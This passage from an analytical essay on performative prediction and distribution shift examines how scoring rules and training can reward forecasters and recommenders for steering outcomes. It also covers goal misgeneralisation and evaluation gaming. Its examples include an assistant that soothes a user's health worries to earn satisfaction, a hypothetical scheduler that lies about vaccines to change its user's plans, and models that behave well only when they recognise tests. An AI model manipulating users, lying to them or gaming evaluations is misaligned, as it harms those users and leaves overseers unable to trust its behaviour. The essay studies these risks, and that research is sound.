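A stricter rule would require the system to leave people's preferences on the course they would have taken without it. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the system can satisfy that rule only by doing nothing. The rule would also prohibit much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, that every version of the person who could result should consider the system's behaviour at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, even this requirement permits only inaction.

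### Why proper scoring rules stop working

Some proposals for safe AI restrict a system to making forecasts. The usual way to get honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, such as negative squared error, under which a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its real probabilities. This is guaranteed only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. A forecaster that picks its report by expected score can raise that score by being more accurate or by making the outcome more predictable. If it slightly exaggerates an honest forecast, it loses very little accuracy, because the penalty depends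 on the square of the exaggeration. But the change in predictability is proportional to the exaggeration itself, so some small departure from honesty nearly always raises the expected score.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the highest expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any such rule, there are cases where forecasts do influence the outcome and the only honest forecast scores lower than another. When they draw the world's response to forecasts at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that a highest-scoring forecast is honest is zero, excluding forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

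Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works out the size of the lie in a simple case. Let p be the honest forecast and α, below one half, the fraction of any exaggeration that comes true. Under squared error, the best report is

p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α)

or 0 or 1 if this falls outside that range. With p = 0.75 and α = 0.2 it is 83.3%, which is the optimal model's prediction for the coin. Audits that fine the forecaster for misreporting bring the report closer to p, but Chan proves that no finite fine makes it exactly honest unless p is 0, one half or 1. A flat fee combined with such fines does work, since the forecaster then earns nothing by being right about a more predictable world. However, the auditor needs some knowledge of the true probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

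A better scoring rule can help when there are only two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecast's influence has a known limit, some proper rule keeps every report that maximizes the expected score as close to honest as the designer wants. But the penalty for misreporting then varies enormously with the true probability. Suppose a change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most half as much, and the designer wants the reported distribution to lie within 0.01 of the true one. By their formula, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 360 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A system trained this way might learn very little about probabilities near one half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that it grows exponentially as the designer asks for more accuracy.

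With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the possible error below a certain level, and when the forecast's influence is small, that level is at least proportional to that influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and squared error, the best report was 0.10 away from the true distribution on average. The simulated responses were random and linear, so this figure doesn't estimate how dishonest real forecasters would be.

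These results concern forecasters that take their own influence into account. Training a model only on old records doesn't reward it for doing this, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the behaviour could still arise. For instance, the model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or developers might choose between models by how well they perform in use.

### Two forecasters in competition

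Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks a forecaster what would happen under each available action, then picks the action with the best forecast. Suppose action A succeeds half of the time and action B a quarter of the time, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker chooses B, and its expected score rises to −0.56, because failure under B is easier to predict. Nobody finds out about the lie, since A is never taken. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with a single forecaster.

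Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the average score of the others from each one's score. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, all the forecasters benefit equally and the gain cancels out. Suppose two forecasters both claim that A succeeds 20% of the time, so each scores zero after the subtraction. If one switches to the true figure of 50%, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, A goes ahead. Before the subtraction, the honest forecaster's expected score is −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22 points.

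Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they like best and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and its main version requires the decision-maker to commit to believing the most favourable forecast. Forecasts for other actions may be somewhat wrong.

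The actions also have to be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about restaurants but not dishes. A forecaster could lead her to order something cheap by predicting that she won't enjoy the meal.

Hudson tested the method on a simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training take into account how the models' forecasts affected the decision. Ordinary training made forecasts more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall. Zero-sum training improved both kinds of accuracy, even when the two competing forecasts came from versions of the model with different parts randomly switched off. This suggests that equal knowledge may not be strictly necessary, although the test was very small.

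### Conditional forecasts

Asking for forecasts under each action also solves the problem of forecasts that can't come true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast is for many cases, the government imposes social distancing and there are few. If the forecast is for few cases, the government does nothing and there are many. No single forecast is right, but the pair "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does. This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision to impose distancing. If it also affected them in other ways, such as by frightening people into staying at home, the pair could fail too.

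Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may have no reason to report it. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules still fail in general, for the same reason as in Hudson's example. One of their two remedies is for the decision-maker to score the forecaster by how well the chosen action turns out. This aligns their interests, but the decision-maker must write down what counts as a good outcome and act on the forecast accordingly.

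The other remedy is to remove predictability from the score. The decision-maker can use repeated outcomes to estimate how much of the squared error comes from the outcome's unpredictability, and subtract that part. In the coin example, the score then measures only the forecast's inaccuracy, so the stable model becomes optimal.

This estimate needs at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs, all following the same forecast, so it doesn't suit one-off decisions. It also removes the reward for steering but doesn't penalise it. A forecaster who lies about action A and is honest about B gets the same score as one who is honest about both, unless the decision-maker sometimes takes A.

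### Aiming for stability instead

Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a simpler alternative: retraining the forecaster repeatedly until its forecast is performatively stable. Such a forecast is honest, and the forecaster hasn't picked it from among the honest forecasts to serve a goal. This method doesn't require competing forecasters or a list of actions, but it works only if an honest forecast exists and training reaches it.

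Their example of a bank run shows that stability does not determine which outcome occurs. A newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Given the assumed response, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. By the example's formula, repeated retraining ends at 10% if it starts a little below 60%, and at 90% if it starts a little above. The forecaster has no incentive to cause a run in either case, but it may cause one because of where training began.

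A forecaster that sought the highest score wouldn't reliably do better. Under squared error, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected score, because a run that is 90% likely is as predictable as one that is 10% likely. To favour the 10% forecast, the newspaper would have to decide that it doesn't want a bank run and choose the starting point or the objective accordingly, which would mean steering its readers on purpose.

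## Is the incentivised kind the only distinctive alignment risk?

New data usually help with ordinary shift, but they don't remove a reward for changing people. That is a good reason to treat incentivised shift as a separate problem. A bolder view is that it is the only kind of shift that poses an alignment risk at all. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. If training doesn't reward a shift, the shift has no tendency towards whatever raises the score.
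2. Training selects for the shifts it rewards, and more capable learners find more of them.
3. A rewarded shift improves the metric while the intended task fails, so monitoring performance doesn't expose it.
4. Closing one route to a higher score leaves the incentive to find another.

If all the premises are true, the problem is what training leads a system to seek, and making the system more robust to unfamiliar data won't solve it. Krueger and colleagues supply material for every premise, but they don't set out the argument in this form or claim that other kinds of shift are safe.

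### Harmful loops without a reward

Premise 1 holds because training on past records lowers the learning term without taking the steering term into account. Retraining can even end at the worst available model, as in one of the examples of performative shift.

But a shift with no tendency to raise the score can still do serious harm. Predictive policing systems use crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then add the crimes they come across there to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove that such a system can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

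In an invented example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records start with 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Each day the system sends the city's only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records one crime. After 100 days the records show 111 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second, so the first looks about 11 times as dangerous. If residents of each district also report one crime a day, the totals are 211 and 110, and the first district still looks almost twice as dangerous. Ensign and colleagues likewise find that reported incidents weaken the feedback loop but can't entirely remove it.

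According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that PredPol, a popular policing system, marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. The resulting arrests became training data, which led to even more policing there.

Premise 1 is compatible with all this, because it concerns the direction of a shift and not the harm it does. But the example shows that the premise needs careful wording. A system that predicts that the next recorded crime will be in the first district is right more and more often as records accumulate there, at least when patrols are the only source of records. The loop has made the data easier to predict because of how police record crime, not because training selected for that effect. If patrols mainly deterred crime instead, the same training would produce wrong predictions. So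 an unrewarded shift may well raise the system's score, but that isn't why the shift happens.

This affects the remedy. Ensign and colleagues change only the records that go into the prediction software, which can then learn the true crime rate. That fix would be less reliable if the city also tried several versions of the software and kept whichever predicted the most recorded crimes, because this would favour a version that happened to concentrate patrols.

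### When developers do the selecting

Krueger and colleagues count automatic methods for choosing between models as meta-learning, the kind of outer loop that revealed incentives in their experiments. They don't mention developers choosing by hand, but this has much the same effect. Each version may cause a shift only as a side effect, while repeated selection favours the versions that cause it.

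Even a single round of selection can have a large effect. Suppose a news site tries out 20 recommenders whose accuracy in use differs for two unrelated reasons. Some predict readers better, and some happen to have narrowed their audience more. The effect of prediction on accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the effect of narrowing has a standard deviation of 2 points. If both effects follow a bell curve and an editor picks the most accurate recommender, it beats the average by about 4.2 points. About 3.3 of those points come from the narrower audience and less than 1 comes from better prediction.

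A defender of premise 1 can reply that selection has turned this into a rewarded shift, so the premise no longer applies. That is right, but the premise then covers fewer real systems than it seems to, because it excludes any system whose owners keep the version that scores best in live use. The line between rewarded and unrewarded shift is also blurred, because selection can be weak or strong. If the editor had chosen between two recommenders instead of 20, the winner would have beaten the average by only about 1.3 points, and 1 point of that would have come from the narrower audience.

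### What a capable learner has left to gain

The unit tests support the claim in premise 2 that training selects for rewarded shift, because a learner with the same loss function failed much more often once an outer loop rewarded the results of its earlier guesses. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give a simple mathematical account of how selection of this sort can work. They treat a model as a weighted mixture of N policies, each of which is a fixed rule for responding:

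π_w(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and the weights w add up to 1. The paper proves that if reinforcement learning adjusts only the weights, every policy that earns less than the highest expected reward in training ends up with a weight of zero. Suppose one policy leaves a site's readers alone and averages 70% accuracy over a year, while another drives away readers with wide interests and averages 75%. If the reward is accuracy over the year, the second policy ends up with all the weight, even if it started with 1%. Real training also changes the policies themselves, which the theorem doesn't cover.

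There is less evidence that more capable learners find more of these shifts. On Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, only recommenders with more than 60% accuracy exploited the incentive. But Williams and colleagues' chatbots didn't become significantly more harmful when trained on longer conversations.

A more capable system can also gain less from steering. The news site's recommender gains 6 points of accuracy when its audience narrows. If a better recommender were right about readers with wide interests 75% of the time instead of 60%, the same narrowing would raise its accuracy by only 1.5 points.

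This objection works only where people are hard to predict because of the learner's limitations. Some readers may choose partly at random, and no learner can predict a random choice. Once a learner predicts as well as anyone could, it can improve only by changing what it predicts, as with the biased coin. So as learners get better at prediction, the total gain from steering may shrink, but steering may also account for a larger share of the improvement still available.

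### Rewarded behaviour without a goal

Premise 2 also doesn't establish that a system wants the shift, or has any goal at all. In the supervised unit test, a learner consists of two numbers, its two guesses, and nothing in it represents the future. If the experimenters moved the threshold for the second guess from 0.5 to 0.7, a learner that guessed 0.55 would keep guessing 0.55, with no benefit, until further training changed it.

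Larger systems can behave in more goal-directed ways, but their goals need not match the latest reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them to find a second object. They then offered 108 agents pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which one each agent reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. But after training on the second object, agents still tended to go for features of the first, even when those features had played no part in the second stage. Agents also paid more attention to shape than to colour, although the reward favoured neither.

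A recommender that training has rewarded for narrowing its audience might therefore have learned to pursue high accuracy, or just to put certain articles at the top of the page. Readers leave either way, so the distinction may matter little to them, but it greatly affects what happens when the developers block one way of driving readers off.

### When the score looks better and better

Carroll and colleagues illustrate premise 3 with a woman who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health brings more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them and helps her order unhealthy food. She ends up truly satisfied, so neither monitoring her satisfaction nor asking her would reveal a problem.

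One objection is that incentivised shift is often what people want. The collision alarm is an example, if its developers score it by how few crashes happen. Premise 3 is false of such systems because the metric and the intended task improve together, so it has to be limited to cases where the designers didn't want the score to rise in that way. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction when they call shift desirable if it is aligned with the system's purpose. But training can't separate the two kinds of shift unless somebody builds the distinction into the reward or the learning method.

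Another objection is that a metric can hide harm that training didn't reward the system for causing. In a study from the mid-1990s, for example, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. Caruana (2017) recounts in a talk that a rule-learning program produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, but this was because they received early and intensive care, which a hospital using the rule might withdraw.

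The researchers prevented this by choosing logistic regression over neural networks, which were the most accurate method but which they judged unsafe to use on patients. Test-set accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because learning that asthma lowers risk helps a model score highly, as Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He thinks the model would be good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

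So before release, the metric can fail to reveal an unrewarded danger just as easily as a rewarded one. After release, anyone who kept checking the model's error would eventually see it rise if a hospital acted on the asthma rule, though by then it would be too late for some patients. With a recommender that narrows its audience, another year of checking shows an even better score. The police records fall between these cases, because training didn't reward the loop, yet every new patrol seems to confirm the predictions. Premise 3 is therefore true of many incentivised shifts, but also of some that nobody rewarded.

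### Closing one route

Premise 4 is the reason Krueger and colleagues give for managing incentives. Designers can discourage a whole class of strategies, such as any that manipulate people's preferences, by controlling which incentives a learner can respond to. They don't need to know in advance what each strategy looks like, as they would if they only prohibited particular ones.

The best evidence for the premise so far comes from Williams and colleagues' ticket-booking chatbot, which talked more users out of their trips once filtering had stopped it from lying about failed bookings. Users still gave higher ratings to responses that kept them from hearing about the error. Carroll and colleagues find a similar difficulty in theory. They compare eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change, and each either leads to influence that people may not want or is so cautious that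 its best policy in many settings is to do nothing.

The premise doesn't apply to remedies that remove the reward. Context swapping largely removed it in the unit tests but not on the simulated news site, so whether designers can remove a reward depends on the setting.

A system that has learned to pursue the score itself might look for another route unprompted when one is blocked. If it has learned only a habit, as the learner with two numbers has, it would find another route only through further training. Blocking the habit and then freezing the model could be enough in that case, but freezing isn't an option for a system that keeps training on live data.

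Sometimes the firm, not the model, has the incentive to cause the shift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm that has performative power to a "price maker", a seller large enough to influence the market price. Suppose the owners of a news site find that advertisers pay more for a uniform audience. They can make their readers more alike by dropping unusual topics, redesigning the front page or buying another recommender, even if the incentive is hidden from the current one.

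If the firm's owners want a uniform audience and the recommender gives them one, the recommender is doing what they intend. The conflict is then between the firm and its readers, and competition from another site might reduce that conflict more than a better training method would.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Even if the four premises were always true, they wouldn't show that other kinds of shift are safe for alignment. Ordinary shift can expose a system that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the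 obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. But "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour in training, so both earned the same reward. The experimenters caused the shift by moving the coin, and the agent gained nothing from it.

Language models can fail in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which option A was the right answer to every training question. All the training data were correct, but the models learned to choose answers by position. Further training without the bias reversed this, though unevenly.

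"Lack of robustness" doesn't fully describe this failure, because an agent can stay competent after a shift and still do the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned in training to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which did little harm to its score. When they replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it competently and kept incurring penalties. It scored worse than an agent that moved at random, although it could see the penalties.

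Methods that usually improve generalisation may increase alignment risk. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans using a model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is wrong, a more accurate model of the world makes the system better at reaching the wrong goal.

A system can also expose its own wrong goal by changing its surroundings. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a simple simulated forest, where trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The best policy was to chop sustainably. But while the agent was still bad at chopping, getting faster always increased its reward, so its experience fitted the goal "chop as fast as possible" equally well. Once it became competent, it cut down every tree in most copies of the forest, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time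 before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently. The agent caused this shift even though an empty forest gave it no reward.

Shah and colleagues' hypothetical scheduling assistant is an even harder case for premise 1. The assistant was trained before the Covid-19 pandemic, when a user always met her friends in restaurants. It should have learned to arrange meetings wherever she prefers, but it learned to arrange them in restaurants. When the pandemic, an ordinary shift, leads her to ask for video calls, the assistant tries to change her mind by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Training never rewarded it for changing her preferences, but the change still has a clear direction, towards the assistant's wrong goal and not towards a higher score.

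None of this shows how common goal misgeneralisation is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it, and the scheduler is hypothetical.

### Opposite effects of more training

Researchers often call a flaw in the reward "outer misalignment", and a wrong goal learned from a correct reward "inner misalignment". Undesirable incentivised shift is a form of outer misalignment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats the two as separate causes of misalignment that can occur together. The two need different remedies, because more training with the same reward can correct a wrong goal but reinforces a rewarded shift.

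In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why such cases matter. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct it. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of later mazes, and going to the corner in those mazes loses more than half of the possible reward, the mouse falls short by more than 0.45 on average.

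To fix this, they let a second program choose the training mazes. It looks for mazes with high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward in that maze. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program can keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent is within a small margin of the best solution to this training problem, its reward is within the same margin of the best possible on any mix of the available mazes. Current methods don't always find such an agent, but they were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than standard training was.

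The proof assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes. That assumption fails for a recommender that earns reward by driving readers away. More training on cases where it earns reward this way would teach it to drive readers away more reliably.

Longer training episodes show the same contrast. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. During training on 25-step episodes, the agent nearly always had monsters around it. In longer tests it destroyed them all, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed instead of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agent then experienced a world without monsters. For the recommenders that Carroll and Dragan's team trained on simulated users, a longer horizon made things worse, because the recommenders could then benefit from having changed users' tastes.

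### When the applicant is an AI system

Strategic shift seems to have little to do with alignment when a model judges people. Applicants who game a credit score don't help the lender's model or show that it has a wrong goal. But when developers test an AI system to decide whether to release it, the system is in the applicant's position. If it recognises the tests, it can behave well during them and differently after release.

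Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that the most advanced language models can tell artificial tests from real use. They also built a small model that, about half the time, answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and otherwise did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A raised the model's accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but cut its accuracy on the same questions labelled B from 40% to zero. Because the researchers built in the refusals, the experiment shows that good results in training can hide a failure elsewhere, but not how often this happens.

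When people apply for loans, the applicant has the incentive and the lender's model learns, but an AI system being tested can both have the incentive and learn. If its developers release whichever version does best in tests, or train on the test results, they reward it for looking good to them, and strategic shift becomes a case of incentivised shift. A system could also behave well in tests because it picked up a wrong goal in training, even if nobody had rewarded it for recognising tests.

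### The strong claim and the weak one

The strong claim, that only incentivised shift is an alignment risk, is true only if goal misgeneralisation doesn't count as misalignment. Goal misgeneralisation does happen, since the CoinRun agent pursued a goal its designers didn't intend after a shift it hadn't caused. One could exclude it by reserving "alignment" for flaws in the reward, but that would make the claim true only by definition. A defender of the claim would also have to classify the policing loop as another kind of harm. That is more reasonable, since the software had no wrong goal, but CoinRun would still be a counterexample.

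The weaker claim is that there may be other alignment risks, but only incentivised shift is a risk because the system gains by the shift. This is true only if "gains" means getting a higher score on whatever is rewarded in training. On a looser reading, the scheduling assistant is a counterexample, because it gets closer to its own goal by changing its user's mind even though that shift isn't rewarded. "Training" also has to include developers choosing between versions, or the editor's favourite recommender would be a counterexample. Finally, the designers must not have wanted the score to rise that way, or there would be no misalignment.

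With those conditions, the weaker claim is close to true by definition, since incentivised shift is shift that training rewards. It still matters in practice because it implies that removing the reward should reduce the shift, as it did when Carroll and Dragan's team added a penalty to their long-term recommender, and that retraining on fresh data with the same reward should not reduce it. The claim doesn't depend on premise 4 or on capable learners finding more shifts to exploit. Those bear on how large the risk is, so a developer could accept the weaker claim and still think a small, frozen model poses little risk.
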